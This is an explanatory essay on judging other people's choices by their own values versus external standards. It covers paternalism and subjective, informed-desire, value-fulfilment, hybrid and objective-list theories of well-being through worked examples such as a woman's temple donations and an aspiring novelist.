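# Judging Other People's Choices by Their Own Values

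## What it means to judge a choice by someone's own values

Every judgement of another person's choice depends on a standard, a view of what would have made the choice good. A doctor applies one when he or she thinks that a patient should have accepted an operation, as does an aid worker who thinks that a family should have bought fertiliser instead of a television. An *internal standard* comes from the values of the person who chose. An *external standard* is one that the chooser may not share. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and doctors have all written about the difference, mostly in separate literatures. A hospital has to pick a standard when it decides for an unconscious patient, and so does a government when it taxes sugar.

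In a hypothetical case, a woman earns 9,000 rupees a month cleaning offices and gives 3,000 of it to her temple. A visitor from abroad who likes her says she is making a mistake. He could mean at least four things, and he would need different evidence for each.

### Four things the visitor might mean

He might mean that she has a fact wrong. She believes the temple spends the money on free meals for the poor, and he has seen accounts showing that it goes on the head priest's car. This is the easiest kind of mistake to establish. He can show her the accounts, and if he is right she will probably agree without changing her mind about anything she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a starker example, a man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. If he jumped because he thought it important to be spontaneous, he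 would not be making this kind of mistake.

Or the visitor might mean that the gift does not serve what the giver values. Suppose the giver is right about where the money goes, but she wants more than anything for her daughter to finish school, and giving away 3,000 rupees every month will leave her without the fees in the spring. This can happen even if she has no false beliefs. She may never have compared the gift with the fees, or she may keep putting it off. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a similar delay by a busy woman who knows that she qualifies for a tax credit, plans to apply next month, and has planned to for a long time.

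This is harder to prove than it looks, because the visitor has to know that she puts the school ahead of the temple. If he knows only that she cares about both, he cannot say that she weighed them wrongly without relying on his own view of how much each should count. An observer can substitute his own weights in this way without noticing, because the values he is weighing are still hers.

But someone who properly criticizes her factual beliefs or her means is using an internal standard, because they judge whether the gift is a mistake by her own values.

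A more ambitious visitor might grant that the gift serves the values she has now, but say that she would value something else if she reflected. Philosophers disagree about whether the values she would hold on reflection count as her own. Nir Ben-Moshe argues in *Internal and External Paternalism* that they can, using the case of Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. A few days after the accident, with a clear mind, Mr. R. asks for his ventilator to be disconnected. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse the request can appeal to the values Mr. R. has long lived by (his "true self"), or to those he would hold with a fuller imagination and more coherent views (his "ideal self"), rather than to her own opinion of life on a ventilator. If she appeals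 to his ideal self, she is partly guessing, because the evidence for it lies mostly in the future, while the evidence for his true self lies mostly in the past.

An obvious objection is that she would still be overruling Mr. R., and it may not comfort him that she does so in the name of a better version of himself. Ben-Moshe takes this seriously and requires that the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating from the views he holds now. If only a conversion or a head injury could bring him to accept it, the values are nearly as foreign to him as society's would be. And if Mr. R. still wants to die after talking his situation through over an extended period, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values.

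The test helps with the temple case. If the visitor points out that the woman has always said a child's future comes before ritual, and that she began giving only in the worst months after her husband's death, she could reach his view from her own. If he says instead that with a secular education she would stop giving, he may be right, but he is predicting what someone with a different upbringing would do. By the same reasoning, he might give to a temple himself if he had grown up on her street.

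Finally, he may think her values themselves are bad for her. She would keep giving however much she learned and reflected, but he believes her life is worse for it, with less food and no savings. He is judging her by an external standard. Ben-Moshe's example is a doctor who gives blood products to a Jehovah's Witness, despite the patient's refusal, because most of society considers the religious belief mistaken. An external standard might also come from a moral theory, or just from the observer's taste. Calling a standard external only describes where it comes from, and such a standard can be correct. For example, many people who would respect an adult Witness's refusal are glad that the law requires transfusions for minors whose religion forbids them.

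### Choice, preference and value

All of this assumes that someone can tell what the woman values, and the vocabulary for that is slippery.

In *Respect for what?*, the philosopher Kalle Grill defines a *choice* as anything a person does while believing that she could have done something else. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not it shows in a choice. A *value* is something she cares about on reflection and over time, and uses to guide and judge her choices. Many preferences don't reflect a value; someone can prefer tea to coffee without caring about tea in any deeper way. Valuing involves more of the person than preferring does. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius said in an interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that, in the best case, desires, emotions and judgements are in harmony.

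The difference between choice and preference is clearest when someone acts on a false belief. Grill imagines a vegetarian who picks up a beef wrap in a cafeteria by mistake. The vegetarian has chosen beef but does not prefer it. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, the economist Koen Decancq discusses a similar example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Romeo could in fact elope with Juliet, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead. His choice does not show that he preferred death to a life with her.

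It can happen without any false belief. The CDC's *Adult Smoking Cessation*, from the US public health agency, estimates that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About half (53.3%) tried, and 8.8% managed it. A smoker who wants to quit may know exactly what cigarettes do. She values her health, ranks a life without smoking above the one she has, and buys another packet. (The survey does not prove that two-thirds of smokers are like this. Some may have meant only that they would like to be rid of the habit if quitting were easy, in which case they may be smoking in line with their preferences after all.)

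A voter may act against her own interest on principle. For example, she owns three houses and votes for a party that will tax them because she thinks the tax is fair. She gives up money, but her choice, her preference and her values all agree. Commentators who conclude that someone must have fooled her are assuming that people vote for their own advantage, or ought to. Economists have sometimes encouraged this confusion of preference with advantage. Amartya Sen found them using "preference" both for a ranking by expected advantage and for whatever a person chooses. But Decancq reports Hausman's view that nearly everyone distinguishes "What do I prefer?" from "What is best for me?"

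The woman at the temple could be like either of them, and a visitor who sees only the gift cannot tell which. She may give out of habit, or fear of what the neighbours would think, and wish that she could stop. Or she may choose to give, knowing that it makes her poorer.

Even when the visitor knows the woman's values, he can criticise them by appealing only to what she values. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review of a book by Tiberius, mentions a person whose obsession with money or fame gets in the way of her other values, and a person who places no value on her health although she needs it for the things she does value. If the woman is skipping meals so that she can give, and will soon be too ill to work or worship, the visitor can object for the sake of her own devotion.

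### What is good for her, and what is right

*Subjective welfare* is how well a life goes, judged by the attitudes of the person living it. In *Books & Papers* on her website, Tiberius summarises one subjective view of welfare, that our lives go well to the extent that we succeed in what matters to us emotionally, reflectively and over the long term. *Objective benefit* is what is good for a person whether or not she wants or values it. The gift might raise the woman's subjective welfare while her diet gets worse, and theories of well-being differ on which change determines whether she is better off.

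Judging her by her values also differs slightly from judging her by her subjective welfare, because people care about things outside their own lives. She may want the temple to be standing in two hundred years. A gift that helps preserve it serves her values even if it does nothing for her. Decancq cites an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone wants a sick stranger to recover. The recovery satisfies the preference, but it is hard to see how it improves the life of the person who wanted it.

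The visitor may also object on moral grounds. If the gift leaves her children hungry, he may say on their behalf that it is wrong, and his complaint would hold even if giving were the best thing that had ever happened to her. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made this distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family deserves blame for failing in his duty to them, not for the extravagance, and would deserve just as much if he had put the money into the most prudent investment. The distinction is less clear for anyone who believes, as Plato did, that acting wrongly damages the wrongdoer's soul, because a moral complaint is then also a complaint about her own good.

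### Paternalism and Mill's claim

So far the visitor has only held an opinion. *Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choice for their own good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the paternalist acts without the person's consent. It would be paternalistic to persuade the woman's bank to block the payment, or to falsely tell her that the temple had closed, but not to argue with her. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi (2016) argues that paternalism is wrong because it substitutes one person's judgement for another's. The paternalist thinks that the other person is defeating her own aims, or overlooking ends she would pursue if she were more reflective or better informed.

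*Means paternalism* is meant only to help people reach goals they already have. Sunstein compares it to a GPS device, which finds the route to a destination the driver has chosen. Means paternalism can still be coercive. A law that forces people to wear seat belts is means paternalism towards anyone who really prefers safety to convenience. The philosopher Sarah Conly, who defends bans and mandates of this sort, holds that interference must reflect people's "actual values, not the values we might like them to have" (quoted in Ben-Moshe).

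The idea is attractive because a government could then intervene on an internal standard alone. Yet Sunstein, who has done much to promote it, called the distinction between means and ends "Important but Troubled" in a heading of his 2013 lectures, published as *Behavioral economics and paternalism*. One problem is that few of the things people choose between are ends. Sunstein takes an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, in which Norma wants an apple and picks a box that turns out to hold a pear. She has clearly made a mistake about means. But as Sunstein remarks, people hardly care about apples for their own sake. If Norma wants them for her health, a dietitian may know better than she does which fruit to eat. If we keep asking what each goal is for, the only end left is a good life, and everything else is a means to it. The visitor could then present his most external complaint,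 that her values are bad for her, as help with her own goals.

Mill's best-known reason for leaving people alone is that each person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about her own feelings and circumstances. He also argued that she is the one most interested in her own well-being. Society has only general presumptions, which may be false, and which it may misapply to a particular case even when they are true. Mill accepted that people make mistakes. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let a passer-by seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river.

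Sunstein thinks the claim holds as a general rule but has taken "a real battering" from research on human error. People put things off and are too optimistic about risks to themselves. Choosing well also requires people to predict how they will feel, which they may not be able to do even if they know how they feel now.

However, Mill's claim is weaker about facts and means than about ends. The visitor may well know more than the woman about the temple's accounts, and he may be the better judge of whether she will have the school fees by spring. But he knows almost nothing about what kneeling in that temple means to her except what she tells him.

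He also made an argument that does not depend on who knows more. He wrote that a person's way of arranging her life is best because it is her own. Someone who accepts this can agree with all the visitor's facts and still tell him to leave her alone.

The dispute remains open. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) describes three camps. One wants mandates and bans, another wants only "nudges" (warnings, automatic enrolment and other measures that leave people free to choose), and the third would at most train people to choose better. Sunstein thinks the case for coercion is stronger where all or most people err, and that leaving people alone makes sense where they differ from one another, know the facts and are unbiased.

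### What argument and evidence can each settle

Deciding whether the woman's own values are the right standard for judging her gift requires argument. A survey could show that nine in ten visitors judged her by their own values rather than hers, but not whether they were right to do so.

An experiment can establish which standard the visitors use. Simply asking them may not, because, as Mill observed, people hold opinions about how others should behave, but no one admits to himself that "his standard of judgment is his own liking".

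Mathematicians can prove what an observer could infer about her values from a complete record of her behaviour, given certain assumptions about how she chooses. Experiments bear on the visitor's claims about means and reflection, because researchers can show people that two of their choices conflict and see which, if either, they change. In hospitals and aid programmes, researchers can measure how often someone who is trying to follow another person's values gets them right. But someone must first decide whether to check those guesses against what the person chose, what they say they prefer, or what they would say after thinking it over.

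## Philosophical arguments that a person's good depends on that person's values

Suppose the visitor in the temple case gets his way. The woman's bank blocks the payments, and a year later she has a fuller cupboard and 30,000 rupees in savings, neither of which means anything to her. The visitor believes that he has made her better off. Whether he is right depends on what well-being is. On a *subjective theory*, her well-being is her subjective welfare and nothing else. An *objective theory* counts at least some objective benefits. (The food may keep her well enough to do things she cares about, and both sides would count that as a benefit. They disagree about what is good for her in itself.)

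### The alienation argument

The best-known argument on the subjective side comes from Peter Railton's *Facts and values* (2003), first published in 1986. Railton held that anything good in itself for a person must have some connection with what that person would find "compelling or attractive", at least when rational and aware. He thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to imagine that a person's good might fail to engage that person in any such way. Railton limited this claim to what is good for a person. He did not think that every kind of judgement has to move the person it applies to, so a thief who cares nothing for honesty may still be acting wrongly.

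The argument starts from the premise that if something is good *for* Ann, something must tie it to her in particular. The next premise is that nothing ties her to a thing that would leave her indifferent even if she understood it and was thinking clearly. So that thing cannot be part of her good. The conclusion that her good depends on her values requires a further premise, that only her own attitudes could provide the tie. Railton's passage does not include this premise, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

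James Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* describes Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Almost everyone would hesitate to tell Ann that these things were good for her in themselves. But Fanciullo thinks Railton's passage commits us to little more than that hesitation. The passage requires "a connection", which other philosophers have tightened into a rule that nothing benefits a person unless she values that very thing. Babies and dogs do not seem able to value anything in this sense, yet happiness is surely good for a baby. Fanciullo also imagines someone who spends her whole life eating, dancing and reading, and enjoys all of it, but does not value enjoyment. By the stricter rule, her life is no better for her than one spent staring at a wall.

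Andrew Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory of well-being has to allow that people can be alienated from their own good to some extent. His example is John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John gets something ordinary that he wanted, such as a window seat. He agrees that he wanted it and has it, but insists that it does nothing for him. A philosopher who thinks that getting what you want is good for you has to conclude that John is mistaken. If John makes the same mistake about everything, he is alienated from his own good, even though his desires determine what it is.

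A subjectivist can answer that John is not completely alienated, because he did want the seat. Alwood accepts that a rule against complete alienation is plausible, but notes that some objective theories satisfy it too. One version of hedonism holds that pleasure is a feeling that is good for people whatever they think of it, and someone feeling pleasure is hardly unmoved. Someone who thinks friendship or virtue is objectively good could likewise say that enjoyment is part of each. The rule does count against the legal philosopher John Finnis's view that taking part in a basic good such as knowledge is good for a person even if it is "emotionally dry". But it also counts against simple desire theories, since a desire can be fulfilled without the person ever hearing of it or feeling anything.

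Railton's passage cannot refute every objective theory. A theory can pass the test without using an internal standard. Consider an ascetic who has thought hard about pleasure and wants none of it. A hedonist of Alwood's kind would say that a pleasant feeling still contains something good for him, even if his distress at having it makes the whole experience bad. That may be correct, but the hedonist is not judging the pleasure by the ascetic's values. The alienation argument makes it likely that a person's responses are related to her good, but it takes more argument to show that her values determine what her good is.

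### Giving people what they want

Subjectivists disagree about which attitudes determine a person's good, and one example can help compare their theories. Tiberius's *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* describes Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has dedicated herself to writing novels, though she has no talent for it. Let's also suppose that Jane is thirty-eight, has written two unpublished novels, and asks a friend whether she should leave her job and live on her savings for a year to write a third.

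According to the simplest subjective theory, it is good for Jane to get what she wants, and better the more she wants it. Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, explains that on the standard version she doesn't need to feel fulfilled, or even know that she got what she wanted. If she wants strangers to read her work, her life is going better when somebody in Lisbon is reading a photocopy of it. Most defenders of the theory count only what she wants for its own sake. If she wants an agent only to get published, having one does her no good if the agent never sells the book.

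The theory has appealed to economists, partly because they can use money to measure indirectly how much people want things. It also has moral appeal. The economist John Harsanyi called it "preference autonomy", meaning that only a person's own wants and preferences can be the ultimate test of what is good for him.

On this theory, Jane's friend should find out what Jane wants for its own sake, and how strongly, and help her get as much of it as possible over her life. Jane wants to take the year off, but she also wants to keep her flat, stop borrowing from her sister and be good at something, and the year may frustrate all of those other desires. Heathwood uses this reasoning to answer a standard objection to the theory, in which a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become allergic to cherries. Heathwood says that eating the pie is good for the man in itself but bad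 for him overall, because being ill will stop him getting many other things he wants. Jane's friend could advise against the year off on the same grounds, without calling Jane's ambition a mistake.

Some people think the ambition itself may be the problem. Suppose Jane wants to be a novelist but has never met one, and pictures a life of long lunches and clever conversation. If she knew how most novelists spend their days, she might not want to be one. The simple theory still counts becoming a novelist as a benefit to her.

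Adding up satisfied desires also implies that an addiction could make your life better. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined offering to inject you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another injection, and to give you as much of it as you need. You would then have an intense desire satisfied every day for the rest of your life. Few people would accept, and it is hard to believe they would be turning down a benefit. Parfit's solution was to count only a person's desires about large parts of her life, or the whole of it. Jane has such desires, but Heathwood points out that some people live from day to day and never form any, and we don't usually conclude that nothing is good for them.

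### What the person would want with full information

The usual fix is to replace what Jane wants with her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she had all the facts and reasoned well. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a version in which the person could perfectly forecast how each outcome would feel. The fix handles the cherry pie case, since the man would presumably no longer want the pie if he knew about the allergy.

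But what is good for a perfectly informed person may not be good for an ordinary one. The philosopher James Griffin remarked that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated everything, but that giving it to him now would do him no favour, because he has not acquired the taste.

Railton avoids this by asking the informed person for advice. He imagines a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no faults in his reasoning about means. This version, A+, says what he would want himself to want if he were about to take A's place. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest of this kind. What A+ wants for himself might be quite different. For instance, he has no use for more information because he already has all of it.

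Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot detect in themselves, and milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Clear fluids would help his body quickly and also ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, an imagined, fully informed version of Lonnie, would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though he knows Lonnie will find them unappetising. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wants. The same facts explain why an informed adviser would recommend the fluids, so a doctor who knew them could give Lonnie the right advice without considering what Lonnie-Plus would want.

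So Jane's friend should try to guess what Jane-Plus would want Jane to do. If Jane-Plus foresees forty rejections and ten years of bitterness, she'll probably want Jane to keep her job. But she may also know that Jane would love the year itself and would always regret not having tried. The friend therefore can't settle the question by noting that the book will fail. A sensible friend would give Jane some of Jane-Plus's knowledge, perhaps through an honest reader's report or an afternoon with a working novelist, and see whether Jane still wants to go ahead.

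### Doubts about the informed adviser

It is less clear that Jane-Plus could exist. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare the lives open to Jane, her adviser has to know what each would be like for the person living it. For many lives a description isn't enough, and she would have to experience them, at least in imagination. Sobel's best-known example is an Amish life. For some people, part of the experience of growing up Amish is not knowing much about other ways to live. An adviser who remembers living as a banker and a rock musician cannot experience that life as they do. She could forget the other lives while she tries it and recover her memories afterwards, but nobody knows how she would weigh so many lives after remembering them all at once, or whether she would stay sane.

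In related objections published in 1995, Connie Rosati stressed that what people can appreciate depends on their personalities. A cautious person may feel the comfort of a settled life in a way an adventurer never could, but be too frightened to enjoy anything the adventurer loves. One adviser cannot fully have both temperaments. An adviser with a mixture of the two would be a third sort of person, with her own likes.

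Rosati also asked why Jane should listen to Jane-Plus. Even if Jane-Plus is possible, the process that created her has changed nearly everything about how she sees the world, and Jane may see her as a stranger rather than a version of herself. Heathwood describes an extreme case where the adviser finds her old self's ignorance so pathetic that she thinks, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". Stipulating that the adviser wants only what is good for Jane would help, but it would be circular, because the theory was supposed to explain what is good for Jane.

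Some philosophers have tried to save the adviser theory by placing limits on the adviser. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Yonatan Shemmer (2011) argues that she cannot want Jane to have a desire that would be irrational for Jane, and that whether a desire would be irrational depends on how Jane could come to have it. The adviser is therefore limited by what she could reliably communicate to the actual Jane. Rosati herself proposed that the idealised Jane has authority only if the actual Jane cares about what a person in those idealised conditions would want.

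Railton had seen that his fully informed adviser might not be defined precisely enough, so he suggested building her up one fact at a time. We often know how one new fact would change what someone wants, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a long series of such changes might lead to full information. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which he called a big "if".

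These objections are strongest against appeals to what a person would want if they knew everything, and a real adviser never needs to make that appeal. Lonnie has to learn only one fact about milk, which he can do without becoming a different person. Jane can read a report on her manuscript. An adviser has less claim to speak for Jane the more the recommendation depends on her first becoming a different kind of person.

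### What suits the person over time

Tiberius agrees that Jane can be wrong about her own good, but drops the all-knowing adviser and starts from the values Jane already uses to judge her life. These values involve emotions as well as plans. For example, a woman who values being a parent arranges to spend time with her child and is disappointed when she misses her child's ballet recital.

On Tiberius's theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfil their values, provided that those values suit them emotionally, can be realised together, and are ones they see as making their life go well. These conditions are meant to explain how people can be mistaken in what they value, as when someone with anorexia values being thin above everything, even though it harms her health and may kill her. Fulfilling one value completely is rarely the best plan. Tiberius gives the example of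 Bob, who is torn between his job and his family. He would probably do better with a fair amount of both than by abandoning one, partly because working all the time doesn't lead to better work.

On this view, a person usually has no single best life. A young woman might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but after twenty years as a lawyer her options are less equal because of what she has come to know and care about.

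Jane's friend should ask what Jane values about writing novels. If she cares most about creativity and accomplishment, she might find them in another art for which she has more talent, or in the creative side of something she already does well. The friend also has to ask whether Jane could change. If she will never give up the dream, a long campaign to talk her out of it may do no good and could end the friendship. Tiberius thinks a helper should set aside someone's present values only when confident that those values are harmful and that the person could change. The helper also needs enough trust, intimacy and tact, and has to be in a good position to know whether these conditions are met. The conditions are stricter for someone who intends to do more than give advice.

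This is how a good friend behaves, and it avoids the trouble with Jane-Plus because the friend works from things that Jane already cares about. But the friend can easily make mistakes. Tiberius advises helpers who know little about a person to start from values that nearly everyone has, such as health, pleasure and close family ties. These are reasonable guesses about people in general, but Jane may not share those values.

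Tiberius acknowledges that a helper's own outlook can easily influence her advice. Joe is gay and belongs to an evangelical church that rejects his sexuality. Tiberius writes that if she were his friend, she would be inclined to talk him into joining a different church. But she recognizes that Joe may be unable to stop believing that he would be damned, or may not care very much about romance. Her suggestion might only show him that she has never understood what his religion means to him. These doubts all concern Joe's own values, and a helper who was sure she was applying those values could still misunderstand him.

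Severe depression raises a different difficulty for the theory. If a depressed person no longer values anything, her life does not fail by her values, yet it is surely going badly. To say that it is going badly, a defender of the theory would have to appeal to values she used to have or might have again, or to a need she has whether or not she cares about it.

### The grass counter and other eccentrics

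Subjective theories seem to allow people to build a good life around almost anything. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls identified a person's good with the plan that person would choose after careful and informed reflection, and he accepted that counting grass was this man's good, a conclusion many readers have found hard to believe.

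The actual-desire theory implies, as Rawls's does, that counting grass is good for the man, because he wants to do it and does. Heathwood sees no reason why full information must change the man's preference. He could know exactly what it is like to have friends or to prove a theorem, and still prefer counting grass. Heathwood reports a suspicion that philosophers who expect him to change his mind are assuming, without saying so, that ideal reflection removes desires for worthless things. If so, they have given up the subjective theory, because some things would then be worthless for him whatever he wanted. Under Tiberius's theory, a critic can ask whether counting grass crowds out other things that the man values, or conflicts with his emotions. If it does neither, the critic has no further objection to make on the man's behalf.

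One can accept this and still think the man's life ugly or wasteful, as Heathwood notes, without thinking it bad for him. The case may also be less disturbing than it seems. If we met a real person who did nothing but count grass, we would be right to wonder whether he was ill or frightened, and Rawls himself thought of looking for a neurosis. Those suspicions are about the man's state of mind, and Rawls's example requires us to set them aside. It is hard to be sure we have done so when we feel that something must be wrong.

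Sharon Street, another American philosopher, makes a similar point about people she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*, who have bizarre values but know all the facts and reason from those values without error. One example, invented by Parfit, is a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. In a 2009 paper, Street replied that we tend to picture someone confused, who will be horrified when Tuesday comes and wish he had chosen differently. A man who really was consistent would be very unlike us, but in her view he would not be making any mistake.

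Some of Street's eccentrics are much more dangerous than the grass counter. A Caligula whose values are perfectly coherent, and who wants only to make others suffer, would have no reason of his own to stop. Street accepts that conclusion, but the rest of us can still have excellent reasons to stop him.

### Reasons and motives

Street's conclusions are about what people have reason to do, which is not quite the same as what is good for them. A claim by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in his essay *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), connects the two. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from the motives she already has could motivate her to do it. For him, these motives include loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response as well as desires. He also held that a desire based on a false belief does not give a person a reason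 to act. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

Williams's main example was Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers, but he has no wish to join and hates everything about military life. Williams asked what the family's claim could mean, if not that something Owen cared about should lead him to join. He held that a reason must be something a person could act on. If deliberating correctly could lead Owen to be moved by the family's reason, he must already have had a motive from which to deliberate, so the reason was internal to him all along. If only a change of heart unconnected with his present motives could move him, then according to Williams the family may wish that he were different, but they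 have not identified a reason that he has now.

Heathwood shows how a claim about reasons leads to one about well-being. Suppose people have reasons only to do what would satisfy their desires. It seems obvious that everyone always has some reason to do what is in her own interest. Both claims can be true if her interest consists in getting what she wants.

Someone who believes in objective benefit can reject the starting point. Parfit did so with another case about pain. A man knows that he will be in agony next month unless he acts, but even after careful deliberation he has no desire to avoid it. On Williams's view, he has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought that the man must have a reason and is failing to respond to it. People can fail in the same way with beliefs. A juror whom no evidence could persuade still has a reason to believe that the defendant is innocent when the evidence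 points to innocence.

Parfit's reply is powerful in the case of agony, because almost no one can sincerely imagine being indifferent to it. Williams's supporters can point out that the man will want the pain to stop when it comes, and that a plausible theory ought to count the desires he will have then. The reply is harder to extend to Owen, whose relatives can offer him only their own admiration for soldiers. It is also harder to extend to the visitor and the temple gift. The woman may have a reason to avoid starving whatever she thinks about it, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to prefer savings to worship.

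### Giving weight to both kinds of value

Parfit made an exception for likings. He thought that enjoying a particular taste or sound is not a response to any reason, but that liking it gives someone a reason to have it. Steven Wall and David Sobel think this allows a compromise. If an unreasoned liking for a flavour can make it good for someone, it is arbitrary to say that an unreasoned desire for anything else never can. The agony case may show that some desires carry no weight, but it does not show that none do.

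Wall and Sobel call their position a *robust hybrid*. Earlier hybrid theories usually held that a person benefits only when she enjoys something and it is also worth enjoying. Wall and Sobel think either condition can be enough. Somebody who much prefers one whisky to another is better off with the one she prefers, though neither is objectively better. A child whose parents make her play the violin may gain from developing her talent and her ear, even if she never comes to like it. On their view, a person's preferences have authority at least when she is accurately informed about what she wants and it does not conflict with something of objective value.

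Wall and Sobel also answer the alienation argument. Philosophers who use it usually insist that nothing can benefit a person if she doesn't care about it at all. But it seems just as alienating to tell her that something she cares about less is better for her than something she cares about more. Anyone who accepts objective goods must sometimes tell her this, so they already tolerate some alienation and may as well tolerate the rest. Wall and Sobel still hold that a life as a whole is good for someone only if it is acceptable from both the subjective and objective points of view. Great suffering can ruin a life full of knowledge and achievement, and no amount of pleasure makes a completely pointless or debased life a good one.

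On this theory, the grass counter's hobby does him some good, since a caring adviser would rather he enjoyed counting grass than did it without interest. But his life probably isn't good unless it contains something else. Jane's friend could tell her that the year of writing may be worth something even if every publisher rejects the book, because she would be developing her skill and her appreciation of other people's novels. If staying in her job would be about equally valuable, or if nobody can rank the two, Jane's preference decides which is better for her. Wall and Sobel suspect that such ties and incomparable options may be very common. If they are right, a person's own values would settle a large share of her choices even though objective goods exist.

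Wall and Sobel don't say how to weigh the two kinds of value against each other when they conflict, and the friend who thinks that Jane's preference conflicts with something objectively more valuable must either defer to her or overrule her by an external standard. They also assume without argument that there are objective goods, so the friend would need some other basis for saying which goods those are.

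## Arguments for one standard of benefit, and its conflict with people's own rankings

Wall and Sobel gave Jane's friend no way to say which goods are objective. The most direct way is to list them. An *objective list theory* holds that certain things are good for a person in themselves, whether or not she wants them, and that her life goes better the more of them it contains. Anyone who accepts such a theory has one standard of benefit for everybody, and could compare the woman at the temple with her neighbour, or with a banker in Zurich, without asking what any of them cares about.

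### What belongs on the list

Parfit described the theory in an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), alongside hedonism and the desire theory. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, reports that Parfit thought such a list might include being morally good, using one's reason, developing one's abilities, bringing up children well, knowing things and appreciating real beauty. Parfit also suggested that the truth might be a hybrid theory, on which these things benefit a person only if she strongly wants them.

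Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes six goods, which are achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, but leaves out knowledge. Fletcher suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, the benefit comes from the achievement of learning what she set out to learn or from exercising an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge separately would count the same benefit twice.

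Fletcher also offers a way to test each entry on the list. If two women's lives are alike except that one has an extra friend, and they seem equally well off, friendship should probably come off the list. To test whether the list is missing something, such as freedom, we can imagine giving it to only one of the women and ask whether she is better off. Fletcher treats the answers as evidence rather than proof, because something that is merely useful can seem good in itself.

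Whoever runs the test has only her own sense of which life is better. A hermit and a hostess might disagree about whether the extra friend makes a life better, and each would think her answer reflected the facts about well-being.

Critics usually complain that such lists are arbitrary. Fletcher answers that every theory leaves something unexplained. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, and desire theorists can't say much about why getting what you want is. That is a fair answer, though Fletcher leaves six things unexplained rather than the desire theorist's one. He also leaves open how much each good counts and whether a life can be good without some of them. An observer therefore can't use the list as it stands to say whether a lonely prizewinner is better off than a popular failure.

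Fletcher tries to avoid the alienation argument by pointing out that each of the six goods involves some favourable attitude. Friendship, for example, involves caring about the friend. He also holds that something can be on the list, and so be good for you, without other people being entitled to force it on you.

The visitor would find little support on either list for his complaint about the temple. Neither includes savings or a full cupboard, which are useful only as means. The gift may well bring the woman self-respect and friends in the congregation. Heathwood points out that the lists tend to contain things people already want and enjoy, so for most actual people, objective and subjective theories will have the same implications about how well their lives are going. Philosophers therefore use imaginary people, such as the grass counter, to choose between the theories.

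In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large survey of philosophers, 53% of those who answered a question about well-being accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory. Another 19% favoured desire satisfaction, 13% favoured hedonism or a similar theory based on experience, and 20% gave some other answer. The total exceeds 100% because people could endorse more than one view. On the meaning of life, however, respondents split almost evenly between subjective (33%) and objective (32%) views.

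About 970 philosophers answered the well-being question. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey. Most of those who did could choose whether to answer this question, and more than half worked in the United States. They also agree less than the result suggests, because nobody had to say what was on the list. A philosopher who thinks that only knowledge and virtue are good for people could have given the same answer as Fletcher.

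### The man who builds a monument

Someone could doubt that any such list is correct and still want one standard for comparing people's claims on each other. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known argument for this in *Preference and urgency* (1975). He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although the man ranks the monument above the food, Scanlon denied that the man has as strong a claim to other people's help with building it as to their help with getting enough to eat.

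A village fund might have 20,000 rupees left to give away. The man applies for stone, and his neighbour, who is hungry, applies for rice. The man says truthfully that he would go as hungry as his neighbour to get the stone. If the fund's committee judged claims only by the applicants' own rankings, it would have to treat his request as at least as strong as a request for food, which hardly anyone on the committee would do.

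Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people *subjective* if it rests solely on the preferences of those affected, and *objective* otherwise. Nearly every moral theory needs a standard of one kind or the other. As Scanlon notes, nobody can tell whether a distribution is equal without a way to measure the shares. The monument case suggests that people use an objective standard.

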